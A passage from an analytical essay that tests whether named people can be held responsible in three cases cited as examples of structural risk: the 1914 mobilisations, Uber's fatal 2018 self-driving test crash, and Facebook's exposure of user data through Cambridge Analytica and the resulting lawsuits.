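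Trachtenberg argues that the leaders understood the danger of mobilising. Russian ministers tried to hide their preparations of 24 and 25 July, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought the measures harmless. On 30 July the French urged Russia to say that it was slowing its preparations while continuing with them. German generals learned of the Russian measures and, largely in response, pressed for Germany to mobilise.

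He concedes that Taylor's side is largely correct that Russia's general mobilisation cut negotiations short. But the threat of war had also made governments negotiate. Bethmann had assumed that Russia was bluffing, and changed course only when he learned of the partial mobilisation. On this view, governments were using the risk of war to pressure one another, so they can hardly claim that they did not know about it.

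It is less certain how well each of them understood it. Luigi Albertini, who wrote the most detailed of the older studies, criticised the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, for misunderstanding the mobilisation plans, according to 1914-1918-Online. Sazonov may have known that he was taking a risk without realising how little time the German plan left. That would make him reckless or negligent, but would not show that he wanted a European war.

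In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spreads responsibility among several governments. He stresses Serbian ambitions to take Austro-Hungarian territory, Russia's encouragement of them and France's support for Russia. He also argues that Russia's decisions of 24 and 25 July made a general war much more likely. The book describes many such decisions, although its title suggests people who did not know what they were doing.

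Two replies to Trachtenberg take positions closer to Fischer's. Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, whereas France and Russia would have settled for peace and mobilised only because they thought war was days away. If he is right, the order of the mobilisations matters little. Stephen Schuker adds that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, doesn't take a side and doubts that historians will ever agree for long. The historians disagree about how to divide the responsibility, but Fischer, Trachtenberg and Clark all think the leaders had more choice than Taylor's famous sentence suggests.

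### Moltke's refusal on 1 August

One episode seems to support Taylor better than any other. On 1 August, as Germany was mobilising, Prince Lichnowsky, its ambassador in London, reported that Grey had offered British neutrality if Germany did not attack France. Kaiser Wilhelm II saw a chance to fight only Russia and told Moltke to turn the army east. Moltke said it could not be done. In Tuchman's version, quoted by the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), he answered that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that the arrangements had taken a whole year. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, who had led the army to victory over France in 1871, would have given a different answer.

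Hermann von Staabs (1925), a former head of the General Staff's railway department, took Moltke's answer as an insult to the department and contradicted him in *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts"). Tuchman reports Staabs's claim that, given notice on 1 August, he could have had four of Germany's seven armies on the eastern front by 15 August. Tsouras (2013) reports the claim as a million men in ten days.

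The book is weaker evidence than these retellings suggest. It has only 85 pages. Tuchman describes pages of charts and graphs, but a reader whose notes appear on Weapons and Warfare found that the chapter on changing the plan is theoretical and doesn't use the details of the existing eastern plan. The same reader thought it was mostly a defence of the railway section. Staabs was no longer running the railways in August 1914, because he had left to command a division in East Prussia. He published eleven years later, when Moltke was dead and could not reply. Terence Zuber's *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* describes several other retired officers who blamed Moltke in the 1920s for spoiling a nearly infallible plan. Most historians reject Zuber's theory that there never was a Schlieffen Plan, but his point about the officers' motives is a good reason to treat Staabs's account with caution.

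Tuchman sides with Staabs. She writes that the deployment could have been altered, because until 1913 the General Staff had revised an alternative plan every year, with all the trains running east. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same book, quoted by Trachtenberg, about the "pull of military schedules" dragging leaders forward. Stein adds that Moltke himself had cancelled the eastern plan in 1913, so by August 1914 its timetable was at least a year out of date. Moltke was probably right that he could not switch plans that evening, and Staabs may have been right that good railway officers could have managed something within two weeks. Their annual exercises included diverting traffic around broken lines and destroyed bridges.

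By his own account, Moltke objected on grounds besides the trains, protesting that France and Germany could not stay at peace while both were mobilised. That was a judgement about French behaviour, and the Kaiser was entitled to overrule it.

Moltke's refusal probably made little difference. Historydraft's *Wrong Information* recounts that the Kaiser still forbade the army to enter Luxembourg until he had heard from King George V. The king's telegram showed that there had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser then told Moltke he could do what he wanted. So the Kaiser could hold up the advance at the frontier for at least a few hours, and he let it go ahead only when he knew there was no British offer. If the offer had been genuine, Moltke's refusal might have mattered enormously.

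### Who made the plans so rigid

Earlier decisions by identifiable people largely set the limits on the Kaiser's choices that evening. When Jervis teaches the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate although both would gain from cooperating, a student occasionally asks, "Who put the people in this situation?" Historians can largely answer that question in the German case.

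Schlieffen chose the attack through neutral Belgium in 1905, Moltke chose to drop the eastern plan in 1913, and their civilian superiors let them. Stein finds that the political leadership explicitly approved the operational planning and submitted to the military voluntarily, whereas the historian Gerhard Ritter saw the Schlieffen Plan as a triumph of soldiers over statesmen. The political leadership did have power over the military. Chancellors controlled the army's budget and turned down generals' calls for preventive war in 1875 and 1887, and Schlieffen probably lost his job over a similar demand in 1905. The Kaiser had also given up some authority, since Moltke accepted his post in 1906 only on condition that the Kaiser did not intervene in military affairs, according to DW's *Helmuth von Moltke*.

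Moltke knew that the plan might fail. Schlieffen had written it when defeat by Japan and a revolution had badly weakened Russia, but from about 1910 German intelligence showed that Russia could mobilise faster. Moltke also doubted that the war would be short. If Matthias Erzberger, a member of the German parliament, can be believed, Moltke admitted within six months of the war's outbreak that attacking France first had been a mistake.

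The staff could plainly have kept updating the eastern plan, since they had done it every year. It is much less clear whether this would have reduced the harm. Moltke could reasonably have expected France to fight on Russia's side in any war with Germany, which would have made an eastern deployment dangerous. But if Germany had stayed on the defensive in the west, it would not have needed to invade Belgium, and Britain would have had less reason to fight. The planners meet the tests for decision and alternative, and Moltke at least knew that the plan's assumptions were failing, but any claim about how much harm they could have prevented is speculative.

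### Who acted on them in July

The evidence against the leaders of July 1914 is stronger. Bethmann took what Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, calls a "calculated risk" when he backed Austria-Hungary. He hoped for a local war against Serbia and accepted that it might become a continental one. He could have made German support conditional from the start. We know this was possible because he tried to restrain Austria-Hungary on 30 July, when it was almost too late. Setting conditions earlier would probably have helped, since Austria-Hungary could not have pursued its policy without German support.

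Similar points apply to the other side. Russia relied on French support, and President Raymond Poincaré did little to hold Russia back. On 6 August, with the war already under way, he privately thought the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept American mediation. Some senior Russians disagreed with Sazonov's policy, sometimes fundamentally, so Russia could at least conceivably have acted more cautiously. Grey acted too slowly. Albertini regretted that Grey had not put real pressure on both sides six or seven days earlier. That is a lesser fault, and it is harder to show that Grey should have known how little time he had.

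July 1914 was also unlike the avalanche that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind, because a general war that month could happen only if several governments went ahead. If Germany had refused to back Austria-Hungary, or France had refused to back Russia, no other power could easily have taken its place, so restraint by one government could have made a large difference.

Copeland's reading weakens this argument for every country except Germany. If German leaders were determined to fight before Russia grew too strong, a more patient Russia might only have postponed the war until they found another occasion. Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilisation section in 1914, thought individuals had mattered in Russia too. He wrote in 1923 that the war was already decided once the Russian government had met on 24 July, but that different men in charge of the army could have avoided it at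 the time.

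## Who was responsible for the death in Uber's 2018 self-driving test?

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when a Volvo XC90 hit and killed her at 39 mph. Uber had converted the car to drive itself. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited the crash as an example of structural pressure.

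The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's data and access to Uber's staff. The NTSB identifies causes but does not assign blame. The law bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

### The last six seconds

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was travelling at 44 mph.

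| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the lane to the left |
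| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as a new object, even though the sensors had followed it moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also made no allowance for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

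At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian. To avoid her, it would have had to brake harder than the limit of about 0.71 g that Uber had set for its software, although the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to rule out a false alarm or let the driver take over. It did not alert Vasquez when the delay began.

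When that second ended, the software still could not avoid the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if doing so would only soften the impact. So with 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked afterwards.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than the errors before it. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking within those limits, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the impact speed only to 30 to 35 mph.

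### Which brake was off

Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the emergency brake was switched off because of pressure to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives another motive, a worry that the brake would make the car overly cautious and make it look worse than competitors' vehicles. Both accounts treat two separate systems as one.

Uber's test car, a Volvo, came with a collision warning and an automatic brake that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that their systems were incompatible. The radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Volvo gave Uber the access it needed to make Volvo's systems switch off automatically.

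The one-second delay was part of Uber's own software. Uber said it feared false alarms, which would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. Safety may have been part of Uber's reasoning, since needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be technically reasonable, but objected to Uber removing Volvo's protection while giving its own software weaker braking in emergencies.

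The mix-up is understandable because Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote nine months before the NTSB's final report. According to the Los Angeles Times, the NTSB said in its preliminary findings in May 2018 that the automatic braking was disabled "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber did not mention a chief executive or a rival in the reasons it gave investigators. Uber's own explanation doesn't rule out pressure from them, but the NTSB's reports contain no evidence that such pressure affected either brake.

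### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other followed the route on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler and gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it increase the number of test vehicles.

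The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and she had no colleague beside her to notice a hazard or object if she used her phone. Uber encouraged operators to report one another's violations, but they could hardly do so when each worked alone.

A camera filmed every operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Uber could not document how often they checked, and said they usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Some managers therefore knew that operators used phones in moving test cars. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

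Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, employed more than 1,000 people. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, it had a technical system safety team but no separate department for operational safety and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management, so the same person was in charge of running the tests and judging whether they were safe.

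The NTSB's reports do not name the head of operations or whoever approved the single-operator rule, the braking limits or the decision to turn off Volvo's system. They attribute all three decisions to the division.

### The warning of 13 March

The evidence about named executives comes from an email that The Information, a technology news site, published in December 2018. Amir Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, sent the email five days before the crash. Miller sent it to Eric Meyhofer, who ran the division; Jon Thomason, its vice-president of software; and five other executives and lawyers. He warned that the software was dangerous, that some backup drivers lacked proper training, and that others kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes.

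Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*, 2018). He also proposed putting a second person back in each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018). Fortune (2018) reported that The Information had checked his claims with current and former employees.

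Miller's figure is hard to reconcile with Uber's record of 37 incidents in about eighteen months. That record covers only cars in self-driving mode, so he may also have counted minor damage and crashes that happened while a person was driving.

The email shows that Miller warned Meyhofer and Thomason, but not whether they read the warning before the crash or what they thought of it. He sent it about five months after Uber removed the second operator, so it cannot show what anyone knew when they made that decision. It does bear on whether the recipients should have kept the cars on the road that week. They could have suspended testing, since Uber did so everywhere the day after the crash. But a careful manager might have wanted more than five days to check one colleague's complaints. The NTSB made no finding against either man.

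### Arizona's governor and the federal regulator

Arizona's decisions are easier to trace to a person, because Governor Doug Ducey issued them as executive orders. In August 2015, he ordered state agencies to take "any necessary steps to support testing and operation" of self-driving vehicles. Companies needed proof of financial responsibility and licensed operators who could direct the car if needed. They did not have to apply for permission or show that their tests were safe.

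The order allowed the head of the state's transportation department to add rules and created an oversight committee in the governor's office. The committee met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. One of its representatives told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety", so it had evidently considered regulation and decided against it. Neither the committee nor the state's transportation and public safety departments had collected any safety information from the companies.

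Ducey issued a second order on 1 March 2018, seventeen days before the crash. It required a written statement about safety and legal compliance, but only from companies testing with nobody in the car. Uber had an operator in every car and filed nothing. Eight days after Herzberg's death, Ducey ordered Uber's testing suspended.

Other states' rules suggest what he could have done earlier. California had required permits since 2014, and companies there had to test under controlled conditions first, train their operators and report crashes. Pennsylvania published stricter guidance in July 2018, asking companies that tested above 25 mph to have either a second person in the car or an enhanced training plan that the state had reviewed. The road in Tempe was a 45 mph road, so similar guidance in Arizona might have led Uber to put a second person in the car with Vasquez.

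But Pennsylvania wrote its guidance after the crash, partly in response to it. California's rules existed in 2015, but they called for a trained and attentive operator, not a second one, and Uber could have pointed to its three-week training course. The NTSB listed the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. It also noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether such state rules work, so it is hard to say whether rules like California's would have saved Herzberg.

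The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, relied on voluntary reporting. Its 2017 guidance listed twelve safety topics and invited companies to submit a self-assessment, which the agency would neither approve nor reject. By November 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. Uber published its assessment in November 2018, eight months after the crash.

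The NTSB recommended requiring these reports and evaluating them. The evaluation would have mattered more, because the guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring drivers' attention was reasonable.

In December 2019 the NTSB sent its recommendations to Ducey, Meyhofer and James Owens, the federal regulator's acting administrator. It wrote to them because they held positions that let them make changes, so the letter to Owens is not evidence that he chose the voluntary approach. The NTSB did not identify the officials who chose it.

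### Would other choices have saved her?

Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. The newer version kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it accounted for the possibility that people might cross the road anywhere. In the simulation, it classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than four seconds before that moment, and avoided the crash.

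This is good evidence that software could have prevented the death, but weaker evidence that Uber could have had such software in March. Uber ran the test itself, and the newer version included six months of other improvements. Still, Uber should have seen the need for one of the missing features before the crash. The division knew that people crossed the road outside crosswalks, but it relied on the driver to handle this hazard. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and its training course prepared them for it.

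Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after it stopped delaying emergency braking. But by then it was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result doesn't show that Uber could have safely dropped the delay at 45 mph in Tempe.

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. In 17 of them, Volvo's automatic brake slowed the car enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, later drove a standard car of the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course. The car either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

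After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on a way to rank braking commands, so that Volvo's system could stay on. It made both changes before it resumed testing in December 2018. The NTSB doesn't say how much the work cost or how long it took, but Uber could have delayed testing on public roads until the work was done.

An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash too. In a night-time test four days later, a police officer driving slowly in the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that Vasquez would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. A second operator might also have seen her, although that person would sometimes have been looking at a screen. Having a colleague in the car might have helped more by deterring the driver from watching television.

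### What the prosecutors decided

About a year after the crash, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe* explains that her office took the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had a potential conflict of interest from a past partnership with Uber. Neither ABC15 nor the Los Angeles Times reported the reasons for her decision. It concerned only the company, so it did not settle whether any individual manager had been negligent.

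Polk returned the case to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, because with only one person in the car a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's one job was to watch the road.

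The two sides also disagreed about what she was looking at. The NTSB concluded that she was distracted by her personal phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that phone was on the passenger seat and she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee. Because of her plea, no trial resolved this. If her lawyers were right, Uber's messages contributed to the distraction, though she should not have been reading them while the car was moving.

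Herzberg's family filed a $10 million notice of claim against the city of Tempe, alleging that a brick path on the central reservation invited people to cross there. There were signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk, but the city replaced the path with rocks after the crash. The NTSB counted Herzberg's crossing as a contributing factor and thought drugs might have impaired her judgement. Her conduct is relevant to the cause of her death, but a company testing cars in a city has to expect some pedestrians to be careless or impaired.

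### How much blame the driver and the pressure can carry

Vasquez was at fault on any plausible account. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. She had taken the training and could have prevented the crash just by doing her job. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

Uber should also have expected conduct like hers. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Psychologists had studied this automation complacency for decades, and in 2017 the NTSB had cited a driver's overreliance on automation in a fatal crash in Florida. After the Uber crash, the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk. Automation complacency partly excuses Vasquez for letting her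 mind wander, though much less for watching a show, and it does not excuse Uber for making one unsupervised person the last safeguard.

The four tests give different results for different choices:

| Choice | Who made it | Knew the risk? | Workable alternative? | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road | Vasquez | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
| One operator per car | Uber's self-driving division; no named person | Should have known | Yes, its own earlier practice | Probably |
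| Rarely checking driver videos | The division; no named person | Yes, after 18 phone violations | Yes | Probably |
| No allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks | The division; no named person | Yes | Probably | Very likely |
| Turning off Volvo's brake without a full replacement | The division, with Volvo's help | Should have known | Yes, though it might have delayed testing | Very likely |
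| Continuing tests after Miller's email | Meyhofer and the other recipients, if they had read it | Unresolved | Yes, but with five days to act | Yes, if they had suspended testing |
| Allowing tests without a safety review | Ducey | Unresolved | Yes, permits as in California | Unclear |
| Voluntary federal reporting | The federal regulator; no named official | Unresolved | Yes, compulsory and evaluated reports | Unclear |

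The single-operator rule is the strongest argument against Uber, because the company had already been using two operators per car, which was safer, and stopped partly to put more cars on the road. The competitive-pressure account has some support here, since a company behind its rivals has a reason to collect data faster, and using one operator per car lets the same staff run more vehicles. But keeping the second operator meant paying another salary and accepting a slower programme, as Uber had done until a few months earlier. When the NTSB reported in 2019, all six companies testing in Pennsylvania had two people in each car. The state's guidance and the death in Tempe had probably encouraged them, but their practice shows that companies could compete with two people per car.

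Uber was also not replaceable here, because if it had kept its car off the road that night, no rival's car would have hit Herzberg instead. Other companies were testing anyway, so Uber's tests added to the danger from theirs. Pressure to move fast might have led to a death in another company's test, which would give a regulator good reason to reduce that pressure, but it did not make this death unavoidable.

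## Who chose to expose Facebook users' personal data?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the erosion of privacy only in a clause, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. Suppose that a profile of each customer would earn a shop two dollars a year in better-targeted advertising but cost three dollars to compile. The shop would have no reason to compile it. If machine learning cuts the cost to ten cents, profiling becomes profitable, and a shop that refuses earns less than its rivals. Soon every shop does it. Nobody has to lie or break a rule, and customers gain little if one shop abstains, because the others hold much the same information.

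Facebook is a good test of this account because regulators, users, shareholders and state governments all took legal action over the same episode, and a jury heard the evidence in September 2026.

### How one quiz reached 87 million people

Facebook let outside developers run quizzes and games on its platform and collect data from the people who used them. An academic built a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife" for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. At the time, people who used such an app often gave it their friends' data as well as their own. Randi McGinn, a lawyer for New Mexico, told jurors that 270,000 people took the quiz but that it exposed the data of more than 87 million, as Bowling reported in *New Mexico, Facebook make opening arguments in state’s latest case* (2026).

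The academic and the consultants are an ordinary case of misuse, since they took data from a quiz and used it to target political advertising. But they could get data on so many people only because Facebook allowed apps to collect data about users' friends.

### What the jury and the judge found in New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general sued Facebook, now called Meta, in 2021, accusing it of lying about who had access to users' data and how it handled hate speech and misinformation. On 25 September 2026, jurors in Santa Fe found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading, as Knauth and Novak Jones reported in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (2026). The 26 statements date from May 2010 to August 2021, and the jury found the violations wilful, according to EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion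 Over Facebook Conduct* (2026).

Some of them concerned misinformation, hate speech or equal enforcement of the platform's rules rather than privacy, according to the Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). Jurors sided with Meta on one point, rejecting the claim that it had lied about removing harmful content such as misinformation about COVID-19.

Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty on 21 October. "Facebook promised users that they (the users) controlled their data. This was false," he wrote (quoted in Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). He found that the deception was intentional and that executives had consistently misled users about how the platform worked.

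*'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) gives the fullest account of Mathew's reasons. Many of the 26 statements came from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer. Mathew found that Facebook continued to make its promises after its own employees had warned that it could not keep them. He also quoted a private email about introducing a privacy change, in which Zuckerberg told colleagues to give users a chance to change their settings "but obviously don't encourage it".

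After the scandal, Facebook promised to tell users when apps had misused their data. According to the order, it notified users about two apps out of thousands, although apps tied to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. A former employee testified that pressure to finish and executives' anger over the cost had weakened the company's investigation of outside apps, according to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*. That is one witness's account, but the jury found that Facebook had misled the public about the investigation.

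### How the penalty reached $25 billion

State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. Jurors could count one violation for each New Mexican a statement could reasonably be expected to reach, and the state did not have to show that the person saw it. They counted 43,899,720 unfair or deceptive practices, plus five unconscionable ones. That averages about 1.7 million people for each of the 26 statements. New Mexico had 2.1 million residents and 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020.

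At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty for 43,899,720 violations would be $219,498,600,000. Mathew held that the violations justified the maximum, citing among other things "the involvement of senior Facebook leadership", as Vanian reported in *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty* (2026), but he cut the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Interest of 15 per cent a year adds roughly $10.3 million a day until Meta pays. The order is against the company, so neither Zuckerberg nor Sandberg owes any of the money.

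### Meta's defence and its prospects on appeal

Meta says it does not sell user data and that New Mexico never showed that anyone had seen the statements, relied on them or suffered from them. Its trial lawyer, Dane Butswinkas, told jurors that advertisers learn only the demographics of the people they reach. He said the state had picked inflammatory lines from email threads that, read in full, show Zuckerberg and his colleagues coming to an agreement. He also said Facebook had spent millions investigating apps after the scandal and had banned about 120 developers responsible for some 80,000 apps. That claim is compatible with Mathew's finding about notification, since Facebook could ban a developer without telling the people whose data the developer had taken.

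In his closing argument, Butswinkas said the state had found only two data breaches in five years (Schuettler, 2026, *Facebook accused of deceiving users in New Mexico*). He asked the jurors how many other Cambridge Analyticas they had heard about, and said the answer was one. McGinn argued that Facebook had an incentive to offer targeted advertising and did little to enforce its rules on outside apps. Butswinkas replied that the company kept its revenue and product teams separate.

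His complaint about selective quotation deserves some weight, but these jurors heard both sides and watched recorded testimony from Zuckerberg, so their verdict is much better evidence than the emails alone.

Meta told ABC News that it would appeal. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". Legal experts told Knauth and Novak Jones that Meta has a strong case for reducing the penalty. Peter Ormerod of Villanova University thought the penalty was weakest in counting people without proof that they had seen a statement. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University suspected duplicate counting and asked how many times the same company could deceive one person. Meta had proposed a ceiling of $3.45 billion, while the state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion.

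If Meta wins only on how to count violations, the penalty may be far smaller, but the finding that the statements were misleading would stand. The free-speech argument is a bigger threat to the verdict itself. Attorney General Raúl Torrez expects an appeal to take three or four years.

### Lying about data and exposing it

The jury decided only whether Facebook had told the truth about its practices, not whether it should have collected the data or shared it with apps. If Facebook had said plainly that any quiz could take data about a user's friends, the state would have had a much weaker deception case, and the quiz might still have collected data on 87 million people. Some of the statements at issue also came after the scandal, so they cannot have contributed to it.

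The deception probably still did some harm to privacy. People who think they control their data have less reason to check their settings, leave the platform or demand a new law, and they can't respond to misuse that nobody has told them about. But the state did not have to prove any of these effects, and the verdict doesn't measure them.

### Why the federal case left the executives' part undecided

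Years earlier, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, had alleged that Facebook broke its privacy promises and then violated the agency's 2012 order, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2025). In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and add a privacy committee to its board. The previous record penalty for violating such an order was the $22.5 million Google paid in 2012, according to the think tank TechFreedom. The FTC's commissioners approved the Facebook settlement 3–2, along party lines.

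Both dissenters objected to the treatment of executives. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter would have sued Facebook and Zuckerberg instead of settling, according to MIT Technology Review. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, she wrote that executives of large companies who control a decision to break the law should be as accountable as executives of small ones. Rohit Chopra criticized the immunity that the settlement gave officers and directors. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) pointed out that the settlement resolved "all consumer-protection claims known by the FTC prior to June 12, 2019" against them under the main federal statute. Zuckerberg would face civil and criminal penalties only for future violations, such as falsely certifying that the company was complying.

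Chopra called the violations "a direct result of the company's behavioral advertising business model" in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019). Mathew later said the deception lay "at the core of Facebook's business model", as quoted in Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump ally’s ‘clearly intentional’ deception with historic penalty* (2026). Both men explained the conduct by an incentive, much as a structural account does, but still blamed the company. A company's managers choose its business model and can change it, although doing so would be expensive for a company that depends on advertising.

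The Republican majority defended the settlement's compliance programme and argued that a court would probably have imposed a far smaller penalty. That worry was reasonable in 2019 but looks weaker after New Mexico's award, although the state sued under a different law and may yet lose most of the money. Either way, three identifiable commissioners chose a guaranteed payment over a trial that might have established what Zuckerberg knew. In December 2019, Chopra told state attorneys general that "the ball really is in your court" (Brody and Larson, *FTC Democrat Tells States*, 2019).

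### The shareholders' case against the directors

A derivative suit in Delaware, in which shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, offered another chance to examine the executives. The shareholders alleged that the board had repeatedly failed to stop privacy violations and had improperly agreed to the $5 billion FTC settlement to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They originally sought at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

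The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled after one day of testimony. A witness said that day that "there wasn't any indication" that Zuckerberg personally had anything to do with the Cambridge Analytica failures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials*. Zuckerberg, Sandberg and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel were due to testify, but the settlement spared Zuckerberg from doing so.

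The court approved the $190 million deal in April 2026. The directors' insurance, not the directors themselves, pays the money to Meta, as Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* explains. Meta also agreed to strengthen its privacy oversight and whistleblower protections.

Meta agreed in 2022 to pay users $725 million in a class action, according to Fortune (2023). In the summer of 2026, it paid $459 million to resolve cases from 46 states and two territories. Of all these proceedings, only New Mexico's ended in a decision on the facts.

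| Proceeding | Outcome | Who pays | Did a court or jury decide the disputed facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2019 | $5 billion settlement | Facebook | No |
| Users' class action, 2022 | $725 million settlement | Meta | No |
| Delaware shareholders, approved 2026 | $190 million settlement | Directors' insurers, to Meta | No |
| 46 states and two territories, 2026 | $459 million settlement | Meta | No |
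| New Mexico, 2026 | $25 billion judgment, which Meta says it will appeal | Meta | Yes, on whether its statements misled the public |

### Facebook's choices under the four tests

Facebook chose to let apps take data about users' friends and to tell users that they were in control. These two kinds of choice need separate treatment.

Facebook wrote the rules for developers, so it decided what data apps could access. None of these cases produced a finding about who approved that access. Zuckerberg ran the company and held a majority of its shareholder votes, so he had the authority to change the rules. He told Congress in 2018, "I started Facebook, I run it, and I'm responsible for what happens here." He was accepting role responsibility, and the statement doesn't show what he knew when the quiz was collecting data.

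In 2011, the FTC announced a complaint against Facebook. The complaint, which led to the 2012 order, alleged that users who limited their information to friends were still sharing it with the apps those friends used. After that, Facebook could hardly have been unaware of the general danger, even if nobody there had heard of Cambridge Analytica.

Facebook also had a workable alternative, which it eventually adopted. In 2014 it announced that apps could no longer take data about a user's friends unless the friends had authorised the app too, though existing apps got another year. This change is good evidence that such a limit was practical at the time. It would have lost the company some goodwill among developers, whose apps helped to keep people on the site. A California judgment now goes further by requiring apps that want more than a user's name, photo, email address and account number to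 pass a review and get the user's express consent, according to PPC Land, though it is little evidence of what was practical a decade earlier.

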